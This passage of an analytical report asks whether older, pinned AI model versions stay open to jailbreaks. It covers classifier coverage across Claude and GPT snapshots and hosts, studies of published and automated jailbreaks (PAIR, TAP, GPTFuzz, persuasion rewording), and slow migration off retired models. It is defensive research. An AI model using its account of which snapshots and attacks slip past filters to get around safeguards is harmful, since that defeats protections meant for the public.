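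The result still matters for old versions because the detector works without changing the weights of the model it protects. A host could put one detector in front of every snapshot it sells and update the protection for all of them on the same day. Chu and colleagues placed Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta, in front of eight models from several developers, and it cut the average success rate of nearly all attacks built on handwritten jailbreaks to about zero. Two other attacks, which break up a question or keep rewriting it, still succeeded more than half the time. With Prompt-Guard and seven other defences running together, they succeeded 34% and 19% of the time.

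Protecting old snapshots also requires the detector to keep catching old jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues retrained theirs on all the data so far, including the early jailbreaks, but noted that this training set grows steadily and becomes expensive to use. Retraining on only the half of the data about which the detector was least certain lowered its detection rate from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly worse than never retraining it. The comparison allowed the detector to block one ordinary request in a hundred. A host that kept only the jailbreaks that still work on its newest model in its training data could save money but lose the examples most relevant to customers on older models.

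The team also built a monitor to find new kinds of jailbreaks. When a model gives a harmful answer, the monitor separates the apparent jailbreak from the harmful question and tries it with ten other harmful questions. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it reports a jailbreak. The monitor caught 51% and 79% of the harmful prompts from the two automated attacks, far more than the detector. But it ignores failed attempts, because the team reasoned that the model already resists them. A host that ran such a monitor only on traffic to its newest snapshot would miss jailbreaks that fail there but still work on older ones.

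### Which Claude models have the filters

Anthropic used models' capabilities to decide which ones got its first classifiers for biological weapons. It released every model before Opus 4 under a safety level called ASL-2, which includes training models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For Opus 4 it added the protections of the next level, ASL-3. These include classifiers, which are language models that read inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

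A model needs ASL-3 protections if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use these kinds of weapons. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 3.7 to be well below that threshold. It reached the same conclusion about Sonnet 4, which has the same date in its name as Opus 4. Anthropic was not certain that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold but could not rule it out, so it added the protections as a precaution.

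Anthropic did not automatically add the classifiers to its older models. It could have, since it had already tested them in front of Sonnet 3.7 in a bug bounty before Opus 4 came out. But classifiers require extra computation for every request and block some legitimate ones. If someone had discovered a new biological-weapons jailbreak in mid-2025, Anthropic could have updated the classifiers and protected Opus 4 within weeks. Customers on Sonnet 3.7, which stayed on Anthropic's API until February 2026, would have had to rely mainly on the refusals trained into the model, unless Anthropic later added the classifiers to it.

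It is unclear whether Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to old model versions. Anthropic later wrote, in an account of its safety policy, that it had activated them for "relevant models", which doesn't show whether any particular old version was covered. Anthropic also reserved the right to turn off the protections for a model if it concluded that the model didn't need them, so coverage can shrink.

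The evidence is ambiguous on whether Anthropic's filters against hacking covered older models. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* described filters on those two model families without naming versions. Taken literally, this would include Opus 4.1, which was a month from retirement. But until October, security professionals could apply for looser filters only on Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Either Anthropic didn't filter older models for hacking, so nobody needed an exemption and customers on those models lacked the protection, or it filtered them and offered no exemptions, so those customers had the strictest filters.

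Even when two models both have classifiers, the settings can differ. Anthropic's hacking classifiers block some probably harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because requests near the boundary are hard to tell apart. Anthropic calls this extra band the safety margin, and made it larger for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for earlier models. A disguised request could therefore be blocked on Fable 5 but get past the classifier on an older model.

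According to *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic also sells one model as both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different levels of safeguards. Fable is open to everyone, while Mythos is available only through programmes for trusted users in fields such as cybersecurity. Knowing which weights a customer uses is therefore not enough to tell whether a filter will stop a jailbreak.

Anthropic deliberately sends some requests to an older model. When filters flag a request to Fable 5 about hacking, biology or chemistry, Anthropic can block it and send it to Opus 4.8 instead, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. This makes sense if the older model is too limited to give much dangerous help, but it also sends suspicious requests to a model with a smaller safety margin. Jailbreaks that still work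 on Opus 4.8 therefore matter to the protection of Fable 5 as well.

Stored data helps Anthropic find new jailbreaks, and the rules for keeping it depend on the model. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. By default, Anthropic keeps inputs and outputs from these models for at least 30 days and has automated systems review them, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Fable 5 stayed on the list after Fable 5.1 and 5.2 replaced it, so this superseded version keeps its protection. Other Claude models remain under each customer's existing settings, and a business with an agreement that Anthropic stores nothing can keep using them that way. If someone jailbreaks an old model through such an account, Anthropic has no stored conversation that would let it find the jailbreak later.

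These are Anthropic's choices, and OpenAI's may differ. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misalignment, but that doesn't show that the same protection, or an equivalent one against biological and hacking misuse, covers the GPT-4o snapshot it will serve until January 2027. Confirming that would take a statement from OpenAI listing the snapshots each filter covers, or tests of the same jailbreaks on each snapshot.

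### The same model on other hosts

Anthropic said that its classifiers for Opus 4 were consistent across environments, including those run by other companies, and that its monitoring and rapid response to jailbreaks also applied everywhere, with some technical differences. If so, an update to the classifiers would have protected Opus 4 on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud as well as on Anthropic's own API.

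InfoQ (2026) reported, though, that for every Claude model on Bedrock before Fable 5, including Opus 4.8, customers' data stayed inside AWS's systems and never reached Anthropic. Both accounts can be true if AWS runs Anthropic's classifiers, and any monitoring, within its own systems. Anthropic would then depend on AWS to notice a new jailbreak there, or on someone finding the same jailbreak elsewhere. This matters for old versions because Bedrock usually keeps Claude models for months after Anthropic retires them. It isn't clear whether Anthropic keeps updating the filters for a model it no longer serves itself.

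Fable 5 changed the arrangement by requiring Bedrock customers to agree to let their data leave AWS. For those who can't accept this, Anthropic is developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the data for misuse monitoring in cloud systems the customer controls. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the service will work on Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry. It is meant for organisations using the newest models and does not require Anthropic to extend monitoring to earlier ones.

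A customer can pay OpenAI for dedicated capacity to keep running a model after its shutdown date, or make a private arrangement for one on Bedrock. The general terms about access after retirement don't specify whether the customer gets the same filters as before or can negotiate different ones.

### Who can loosen the filters

Some customers can have the filters around a model relaxed, so a fix made in those filters may not reach them. Since 2025 Anthropic has let organisations that pass its checks apply for exemptions from certain actions of its biological-weapons classifiers. For hacking, it offers three levels of access. The first is for people who defend systems, the second for companies that test systems through authorised attacks, and the third for those who test critical systems such as power grids. The second is limited to 75 users by default and the third to 25. All three still prohibit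 some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

Access to looser hacking filters depends on the host. In July 2026, customers could apply for them on Anthropic's own services and Microsoft Foundry but not on Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, so the strictest defaults were on the two platforms Anthropic does not operate. By early December, Google Cloud customers could apply too, but Bedrock customers had to wait for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The programme then covered Opus and Sonnet models from version 5.5 onward, and Mythos from 5.1.

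By default, these exemptions apply only to work on the customer's own systems. Anthropic had not yet begun accepting requests for exemptions for products whose customers can prompt the model directly. A business should therefore not be able to build a public chatbot on a loosened model, which limits exposure through pinned applications. The business can still misuse its own access, and Anthropic requires data retention from most members of the programme so that it can check for misuse.

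### How far each fix spreads

The table below shows which versions and hosts each kind of fix reaches. The classifier and monitoring entries describe Anthropic's models and may not hold for other developers'.

| Fix | Versions it reaches | Hosts it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Training that resists the jailbreak | The new snapshot, and any program whose alias moves to it | Each host when it offers the new snapshot |
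| Changed weights in a preview model | That preview only | Azure permits this; practice elsewhere may differ |
| Security patch to the server software | Any version running on that software, but the patch does not stop jailbreaks | The host that applies it |
| Retrained classifier for biological weapons | In May 2025, Opus 4 but not Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 3.7; later coverage of older models unclear | For Opus 4, all platforms, according to Anthropic |
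| Retrained classifier for hacking | Recent Opus, Sonnet and Fable models; coverage of Opus and Sonnet models before Opus 4.7 unclear | Unclear for models that Anthropic has retired and another host still sells |
| Larger safety margin in a classifier | The model for which Anthropic sets it, such as Fable 5 | Not stated host by host |
| Monitoring of stored conversations | Fable and Mythos from version 5 by default; other models according to the customer's settings | All platforms for Fable and Mythos; Anthropic does not see data from earlier Claude models on Bedrock |
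| Retirement, or rerouting to a newer model | Every pinned copy of that version | Only the host that does it |
| Any filter on an open-weight model | Whichever version the person running it chooses to filter | Only the computers where that person installs it |

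## Are older versions easier to jailbreak than their successors?

If a host does not update the filters around an old snapshot, the snapshot's resistance to jailbreaks depends mainly on its weights. In tests of successive versions, public jailbreaks usually work better on the older one. The results are less clear for attacks that a program generates anew against each model, and in several cases the newer version was less resistant than its predecessor.

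These tests report either an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts judged successful, or a refusal rate, which is roughly the opposite. Each study uses its own questions and its own rule for what counts as a success or a refusal, so a 10% rate in one study isn't comparable to a 10% rate in another. Comparing versions within one study is more reliable, as long as they were tested the same way.

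### Published jailbreaks

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, mostly on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. The team combined some of them with questions that OpenAI's usage policy forbids, in 13 categories such as malicious software, fraud and legal advice. They used a language model to classify whether each reply directly answered the question. The table gives the success rates on three snapshots of GPT-3.5 from 2023. The "main" prompts come from the 11 largest families of similar jailbreaks, and the "other" prompts are 129 sampled at random from smaller families.

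| GPT-3.5 snapshot | Question alone | Main prompts, average | Best main prompt | Other prompts, average | Best other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The June snapshot was almost as easy to jailbreak as the March one, so a later date in a model's name does not guarantee a fix. But about 71% of the prompts, including those that had worked best before, succeeded less than 10% of the time on the November snapshot.

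The November snapshot was much less likely to answer a forbidden question with a typical jailbreak added than the same question asked plainly. When the team attached the failed jailbreaks to harmless questions, such as a simple sum, the model refused those too. It had apparently learned to recognise the jailbreaks, or OpenAI had put a filter in front of it that did. Such a fix is easy to get around. Light automated rewording raised the average success rate from 10% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, and the best prompt's rate from 48% to as much as 86%. Beating the original prompt usually took fewer than ten attempts. Even so, the reworded prompts did no better on average than the plain question.

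Plain questions succeeded so often because the test included subjects on which GPT-3.5 rarely refused to answer. The March snapshot answered 97% of the plain questions about political lobbying and 78% of those asking for a legal opinion, but only 5% of those about illegal activity. Jailbreaks raised the figure for illegal activity to 52%. The averages therefore understate how much jailbreaks increase the success rate of clearly dangerous requests.

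*All in How You Ask for It* (Takemoto, 2024) used the same 390 questions and counted a question as broken if any of 24 published jailbreaks got an answer. This rule gives higher rates than Shen's because it allows many tries. On the November 2023 snapshot, the published jailbreaks broke 51% of the questions, while asking each question up to 25 times without a jailbreak broke 34%. The jailbreaks broke only 10% of the questions about illegal activity and 9% of those about malicious software.

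The pattern is unsurprising because people share jailbreaks that work on the models available at the time, and developers can use those jailbreaks to train the next version. A test built from 2023 prompts therefore favours later models, and it does not measure how well they resist prompts written to target them.

Two studies from 2026 include newer models. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods with 60 malicious questions on four Llama models from Meta and eight GPT models from OpenAI. Success rates fell as models got newer, most clearly within one family. The researchers appear to have prepared a single set of 660 prompts. If they sent the same prompts to every model, the result mainly shows that fixed attacks work less well on newer models, as in the earlier studies.

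JailMeter counts an attack as successful only if the reply shows an understanding of the malicious request and answers it completely. Huang and colleagues noticed that smaller models sometimes had lower attack success rates than larger ones because they could not follow a complicated jailbreak and replied off topic. An old, weak snapshot can therefore look more resistant than it is, which makes the decline in success rates among newer, more capable models more convincing.

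Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's models for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Part of the study used six fixed ways of disguising a request, none of which changes when the model refuses. Of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 (0.17%) worked on Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 (0.04%) on Claude Fable 5. Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable, but both rates are so low that someone who knew only these disguises would gain little by choosing it. By contrast, Shen and colleagues measured a gap of more than fifty percentage points between June and November 2023.

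### Attacks that adapt to the model

An adaptive attack uses a program, usually another language model, that revises a request after each reply until it gets an answer. Training a model on known jailbreaks helps less against adaptive attacks, because the prompt that works may be unlike any of those jailbreaks.

In Takemoto's experiment, an automated method of this kind jailbroke the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 on 81% of the questions, taking about four rounds on average. It succeeded on 73% of the questions about malicious software, eight times the rate of the published jailbreaks, and on 60% of those about illegal activity. Takemoto also ran the method on the March and June snapshots and reported that it still worked after model updates. The safeguard that made the prompts in Shen's collection almost ineffective therefore did not protect the same snapshot against a program that wrote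 its own prompts.

*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023, since extended to later models) tested ten OpenAI snapshots with three automated attacks. GPTFuzz varies jailbreaks written by people. PAIR and TAP use a language model to rewrite the request in response to the target's replies, and TAP explores several lines of rewriting at once. The questions came from Chu and colleagues' question set, and GPT-4 judged the replies. The table shows how often each snapshot refused, so higher figures mean safer snapshots.

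| Snapshot | Plain request | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 71.3% | 14.4% | 25.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 100% | 56.2% | 36.3% | 38.7% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 97.5% | 25.0% | 23.1% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 53.7% | 20.6% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 91.2% | 33.8% | 55.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | 85.0% | 53.7% | 68.1% | 78.7% |
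| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 69.4% | 13.7% | 63.4% | 71.9% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 53.7% | 21.9% | 10.6% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 68.1% | 45.6% | 21.9% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 71.9% | 55.0% | 22.5% | 35.0% |

The GPT-3.5 rows show why known and adaptive attacks need separate treatment. Between the June 2023 and January 2024 snapshots, refusals of plain requests rose from 71% to 98%, and Chu and colleagues found that most handwritten jailbreaks had stopped working. But the January snapshot was no better against PAIR and TAP, so customers who upgraded were much better protected against prompts copied from a website but not against attackers running either of those programs.

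The three GPT-4o snapshots improved with each release, though only slightly against PAIR. The August 2024 snapshot, which OpenAI plans to serve until January 2027, refused 21.9% of PAIR's attempts, and the November one refused 22.5%, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The November snapshot did better than the August one by about nine points against GPTFuzz and by seven or eight against TAP.

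Over three successive versions of Alibaba's open-weight 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, refusals of plain harmful requests rose from 22% to 69% and then 92%. Refusals fell from 35% to 15% against the PAIR jailbreak attack and from 36% to 21% against TAP, but rose from 9% to 24% against GPTFuzz, which builds on handwritten prompts. Testing only plain requests would have made each release look much safer than the last.

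### Newer versions that resist less

Some of the declines in the OpenAI table are large. The January 2024 snapshot of GPT-3.5 was less than half as resistant to GPTFuzz as its predecessor, and it also did worse on the other two attacks. The April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo refused 14% of GPTFuzz's attempts, down from 54% for the January preview. The largest decline was from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o. The April GPT-4 Turbo refused 63% of PAIR's attempts and 72% of TAP's, while the first GPT-4o snapshot, a month later, refused 11% and 21%.

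A newer version may be easier to jailbreak than its predecessor because strong safety training can make a model worse at other work, which the developer then tries to repair. The November 2023 GPT-3.5 was the most resistant of the three GPT-3.5 snapshots and also the least useful in Liu's other tests. It correctly labeled sentences as positive or negative 19% of the time, compared with 87% for the June snapshot and 74% for the January one, partly because it often ignored the required answer format. Liu's team suspected that the systems OpenAI had introduced to enforce its usage policies also harmed performance on other tasks.

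Liu and colleagues could not examine OpenAI's training, so they tested the effects of safety training on a small Qwen model. Training it on about 20,000 safety examples raised its refusal rate against PAIR from 17% to 86% and against TAP from 16% to 91%. Its accuracy at labelling sentiment fell from 84% to 52%. It also got worse at two other language tasks, but better at two on which it had originally scored almost nothing. The experiment shows that developers can make a model more resistant through training, and that doing so crudely can weaken its other abilities. The figures are consistent with OpenAI having loosened GPT-3.5 in January 2024 to avoid such losses, but the experiment does not show that this was the reason.

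The absolute rates in Liu's table probably exaggerate the number of useful answers. Liu's team took its judging instructions from Chu and colleagues, who counted a reply as a success if it contained any of the requested information, even if the reply broke off. Huang and colleagues applied these instructions to 330 replies that people had already labelled by the stricter JailMeter rule. The judge found 99% of the real successes, but only 24% of the replies it called successes were real. This is compatible with the 95% agreement with human reviewers that Chu and colleagues had reported, because Huang's team removed obvious refusals, which are easy to judge, and required a complete answer.

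The judging instructions from Shen and colleagues erred in the opposite direction in Huang's test, where the judge recognised none of the successful jailbreaks. Yet Shen's own study recorded success rates of nearly 70%, so the results must also depend on which model does the judging and how hard the replies are to classify. If a judging rule makes the same errors on every version, the versions keep their ranking. The ranking may change if a newer model tends to give vague, partly relevant answers where an older one refused, because a lenient judge would rate the newer model as less safe even though its answers did little to help an attacker.

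### Three Anthropic models in 2026

Franco dealt with this problem by using five judge models from five companies and counting a jailbreak only if at least four agreed that the reply was harmful. The study tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. It tried two attacks on each request, for a total of 15,652 attempts per model. One was TAP, and the other was a "persuasion" attack that rewords the request once without using the model's reply.

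| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, success rate | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion, success rate | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Both together, if one judge is enough | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| Both together, if all five must agree | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |
| Attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP, among attempts that drew a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
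| Persuasion, among attempts that drew a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, was three times as easy to break as Fable 5, its direct predecessor. Opus 4.8 belongs to a different product line, so its rank is less informative about successive versions. It did worse than Fable 5.1 when the rule required only one or two judges' votes, and better when it required three or more. Fable 5 was the safest under every rule.

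Fable 5's advantage over Fable 5.1 comes partly from returning nothing to 44% of the attempts, since an empty reply cannot be harmful. Among the attempts that did draw a reply, TAP succeeded almost as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8, and only slightly more often on Fable 5.1. For persuasion, the gap between the two Fable models was just as wide among these attempts as it was across all attempts. The study could not determine whether the empty replies came from the model or from one of Anthropic's filters in front of it. The effect on a customer is the same either way, but only a filter could also protect an older snapshot.

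The ranking also varies by subject. On cybersecurity requests, the two attacks succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.28% against Fable 5 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1. Anthropic's wider safety margin in the hacking filters for Fable 5 may explain some of the difference. Fable 5.1 was the weakest in seven of the ten categories, including economic crime and psychological manipulation, but on requests that endangered children, TAP succeeded 5.5% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 10.2% against Fable 5.

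The main weakness of the comparison is that Franco changed the attacking model between rounds. An open-weight Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights wrote the attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and some months later a newer Qwen3.8 model with 27 billion weights wrote those on Fable 5.1. A better attacker would make Fable 5.1 look weaker than it is. Franco gives three reasons to think this does not explain the whole difference: the two attackers are similar in size and origin, a better attacker should have raised success rates about equally for both kinds of attack, and it should not have made Fable 5.1 look safer on child-safety requests.

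The argument from equal effects is not very strong. TAP lets a mediocre attacker try again, while the persuasion attack gets one attempt, so the attacker's writing quality could easily matter more for the persuasion attack. That attack also accounts for about two-thirds of the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The child-safety result is better evidence that the two models really differ, but it concerns a category in which Fable 5.1 improved. Franco considers the direction of the change defensible but its size uncertain, and notes that running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the matter. Nobody had done this when the study came out.

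Another change, this time in the scoring, probably had the opposite effect. During TAP, a scoring model marks apparent successes, and only those go to the five judges. For Fable 5.1 the attacking model did its own scoring, and the judges confirmed 94% of what it marked, compared with 60% for Fable 5. A scorer that marks only clear cases probably misses more doubtful ones, so the TAP figure for Fable 5.1 may be too low. Franco also checked only small samples of the judges' decisions by hand. In about a fifth of the confirmed cases from one sample, the reply began by refusing or by framing itself as educational, then supplied the harmful content.

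Despite these doubts, the study fits with Liu's results on OpenAI's models. In both, a newer version improved on its predecessor in one respect but was worse in another, which comparing release dates alone would have hidden. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which the study does not cover.

### Why the exposure argument needs only the published jailbreaks

Superseded models are a concern when a particular jailbreak works on the old snapshot but fails, or works much less often, on a newer one, and users can still access the old snapshot without a filter that catches the jailbreak. This can happen even if the newer version is not safer in general.

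The prompts in Shen's collection, for example, succeeded two-thirds of the time on the June 2023 GPT-3.5 and a tenth of the time on its November successor. OpenAI did not shut down the June snapshot until September 2024, so unless it put a filter in front of that snapshot, the prompts remained useful there for about ten months after the more resistant version came out. They were not hard to find, either. The oldest of the five most effective prompts had been online for more than 240 days when Shen and colleagues studied it. A new attack that worked better on the November snapshot would have been a separate problem for customers, and would not have shortened the window of exposure on the June snapshot.

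Adaptive attacks can make the window matter less, because someone who can break the newest version with an automated program has less reason to look for an old one. Non-experts can run these attacks too. Franco used freely available models, and most of the successes came in the first round or two. But these attacks got harmful answers to fewer than one in ten requests, whereas the best published jailbreaks of 2023 worked nearly every time on model snapshots from that spring. An old version is most attractive to an attacker when a reliable public jailbreak still works on it and newer versions can be broken only occasionally.

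The general comparison between versions matters when a customer is deciding whether upgrading would make it safer. A business that replaced the April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo with the first GPT-4o would no longer have been exposed to any jailbreaks that OpenAI had fixed in between, but by Liu's figures it would have become much easier to attack with PAIR or TAP. On Franco's figures, a business that stayed on Fable 5 was better protected against persuasion than one that upgraded to Fable 5.1. Pinning can therefore preserve a strength as well as a weakness, and a customer can find out which only by testing both versions on the kinds of request that its product might receive.

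## How quickly do customers leave an old version, compared with software patching?

A jailbreak that only a newer snapshot resists keeps working on a business's product until the business moves the product to that snapshot. Researchers have measured the same kind of delay in ordinary software for more than twenty years. They call the rate at which users install an available fix patch uptake.

### Patch uptake in ordinary software

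In the simplest model, the same fraction of unpatched machines gets the fix each day, so the number of unpatched machines falls quickly at first and then more slowly. The share still unpatched after t days is e^(−βt), where β is the daily rate. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), which models how technology might change attack and defence, sets β at 1/144, so the half-life, the time for half of the unpatched machines to get the fix, is 144 × ln 2, or about 100 days. At this rate, 81% of machines are still unpatched after a month, 29% after six months and 8% after a year.

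The 100-day figure comes from an earlier finding that about half of all vulnerabilities reached 50% uptake within that time. The data included some of the time vendors spent writing the patches, which makes customers look a little slower than they were.

Arbaugh and his co-authors had only reports of break-ins to work from in 2000, so *Windows of Vulnerability* shows the uptake of patches indirectly. Besides phf, they studied flaws in IMAP, a mail server program, and BIND, which translates internet names into numerical addresses. Break-ins through phf and IMAP continued for a year or more after the fix, but those through BIND lasted about six months. The researchers attributed the difference to closer management of BIND servers, which the whole internet depends on. Reported break-ins can also fall because attackers lose interest, so these periods are only a rough guide to when administrators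 installed the patches.

By 2014 researchers could count vulnerable machines directly. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. The OpenSSL project released a patch on 7 April 2014, the day the flaw became public. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated that the flaw had initially affected between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular websites. After 48 hours, the 100 most popular sites had all patched, but 11.5% of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable. By 4 June, 3.1% were.

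Most of that improvement came in the first two weeks. Of the sites that were vulnerable on 9 April, 73% had patched within a month of disclosure. If the rest had patched at the same rate, about 1% of sites would have been vulnerable on 4 June, a third of the actual figure. A single half-life therefore fits Heartbleed poorly, because most sites patched quickly and the rest patched much more slowly.

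The pace of patching depended heavily on a few companies. Ten networks, most of them belonging to web hosting or cloud companies, contained 57% of the vulnerable servers on the internet but only 9% of all encrypted ones. When several of them patched on 22 and 23 April, the share of vulnerable servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in a day. Some of the slow operators also seem not to have known that their servers were vulnerable, even though Heartbleed had been in the news for weeks. Three weeks after disclosure, Durumeric and colleagues began contacting the remaining operators in two waves. Patching was 47% higher among those they had contacted than among those still waiting to be contacted.

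More recent figures show organisations patching more slowly. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), organisations in 2025 fully fixed 26% of the flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as known to be used by attackers, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) puts the sample at 13,000 organisations. The median organisation also had 50% more of these flaws to fix, so the slowdown may reflect workload more than neglect.

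Qualys, a security company, supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) uses the same data and reports that 35% of vulnerable instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% a year earlier, and that 9% had no prospect of being fixed soon. The median time from detection to repair was nine days, compared with Verizon's 43. The difference is probably because Qualys counts each repair separately, while Verizon measures the time until an organisation finishes all its repairs. Qualys sells tools that automate patching and uses the figures to argue for them.

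Verizon also tracked unsafe settings in companies' cloud accounts. Correcting these settings is more like changing a model name than patching is, because it means changing a value rather than installing software. Companies fixed half of the cases of missing or weak multifactor login within a month, but took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions. An easy change can therefore wait a long time if nobody has a pressing reason to make it.

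### When applications leave a retired model

The most direct evidence on hosted models comes from *When the Model Retires*, a September 2026 paper by Hyungjin Lukas Kim of Myongji University. Kim searched the code-hosting site GitHub for commits (saved changes to a project) that mentioned a retired model or service along with words such as "deprecated" or "migrate", and found 22,555 in 17,703 projects. Kim matched 5,139 of these to an official retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and 3,933 of the matched commits concerned a model or service the provider had already shut down.

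Developers made 72% of those 3,933 changes after the shutdown date. Kim's corrected estimate is 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%. The median change came 39 days after shutdown and 158 days after the provider announced it.

The correction came from two graduate researchers in Kim's group, who independently labelled a sample of 300 commits. On five of their six questions, their Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) was between 0.89 and 0.95. They judged 62% of the commits to be genuine migrations. The rest included updates to lists of models, unrelated changes and moves to the model being retired. These false matches were more common before the shutdown dates than after, so the raw count overstated how punctual developers were.

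The two researchers classed 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a working product, 45% as planned changes with no breakage mentioned, and 14% as tidying up lists of models. Some of these projects may have stopped using the old model earlier, or may not have been in active use. The share of applications exposed to old jailbreaks until the last day is therefore probably below 82%, even within this sample.

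The sample also leaves out developers who switched as soon as a better model appeared, because Kim excluded commits made more than 30 days before the deprecation announcement. The 82% therefore describes only people who were still on the old model around the time of that announcement. Unmaintained projects are missing too, and because they never migrate, leaving them out biases the result the other way.

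All of the code was public, and companies with private code and dedicated staff may do better. However, popular projects were no more punctual than obscure ones. The uncorrected share of late changes was 72% among projects with no GitHub stars and 74% among those with at least 100. In the 85 projects that went through two or more retirements, 73% of changes were late both the first time and afterwards, although the median delay after shutdown fell from 45 days to 22.

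Only 9% of the late changes came within a week of shutdown, 27% within a month and 55% within three months. The median delay was therefore a little under three months, close to the 100-day half-life for patches. This suggests that many of these projects get little attention. The delay doesn't add to the exposure unless the application can reach the model on another host, because requests to a model that has been shut down fail.

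### Whether longer notice helps

Kim found that 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models were late, compared with 66% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. Anthropic had given between 60 and 114 days' notice. Only 13% of developers were late in leaving OpenAI's Assistants API, which OpenAI shut down in August 2026 after a year's notice. The table gives the study's figures for each retirement before the correction for false matches, including 14% for the Assistants API.

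| Retired model or service | Notice in days | Commits | Made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 218 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 61 | 92 | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 308 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 750 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 335 | 91% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 53 | 98% |
| DALL-E 2 and 3 (image generators) | 179 | 37 | 81% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 85 | 59% |
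| o1-mini | 182 | 29 | 79% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 113 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 105 | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 217 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | At least 365, but not a firm date | 1,053 | 47% |

Kim used a logistic regression to estimate how notice affects the odds of a late change (the number of late changes for each punctual one). The coefficient on the natural logarithm of the notice period was −1.36 after correcting for false matches, so multiplying the notice by about 2.7 cuts the odds by about three quarters. If 89% of developers are late after 60 days' notice, the regression predicts about 64% would be late after 180 days. Without the correction, the coefficient was −1.52. Google does not publish its announcement dates, and when Kim added its models using assumed notice periods, the coefficient weakened to −0.95.

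This estimate probably overstates both the size and the certainty of the effect of notice. Excluding the Assistants API, about 78% of changes away from OpenAI's models in the table were late, compared with 86% for Anthropic's, although OpenAI's notice periods were two to four times as long as most of Anthropic's. Kim points out that leaving the Assistants API means rewriting code rather than changing a model name, which may encourage people to plan. The regression also treats thousands of commits as separate evidence about notice, although there were only about a dozen notice periods to compare. When each retirement is counted once, the correlation between notice and lateness is −0.53 (p = 0.06), just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

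So a year's notice may well work better than two months', but the case for six months is weaker. A longer notice period also keeps the old model available for longer, including to people who want it for its weaknesses.

Whether the shutdown date is firm may also matter. In early March 2026 Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June. From February to July, developers made 23 to 29 commits a week to move off the model, with no rush before either date or after the shutdown. In the first week after Anthropic shut down Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3 Haiku and Opus 4.1, developers made 25 times the usual weekly number of changes. Kim could not tell whether Gemini 2.0 Flash saw no such rush because Google had switched it off gradually or because fewer projects depended on it.

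### Why customers wait

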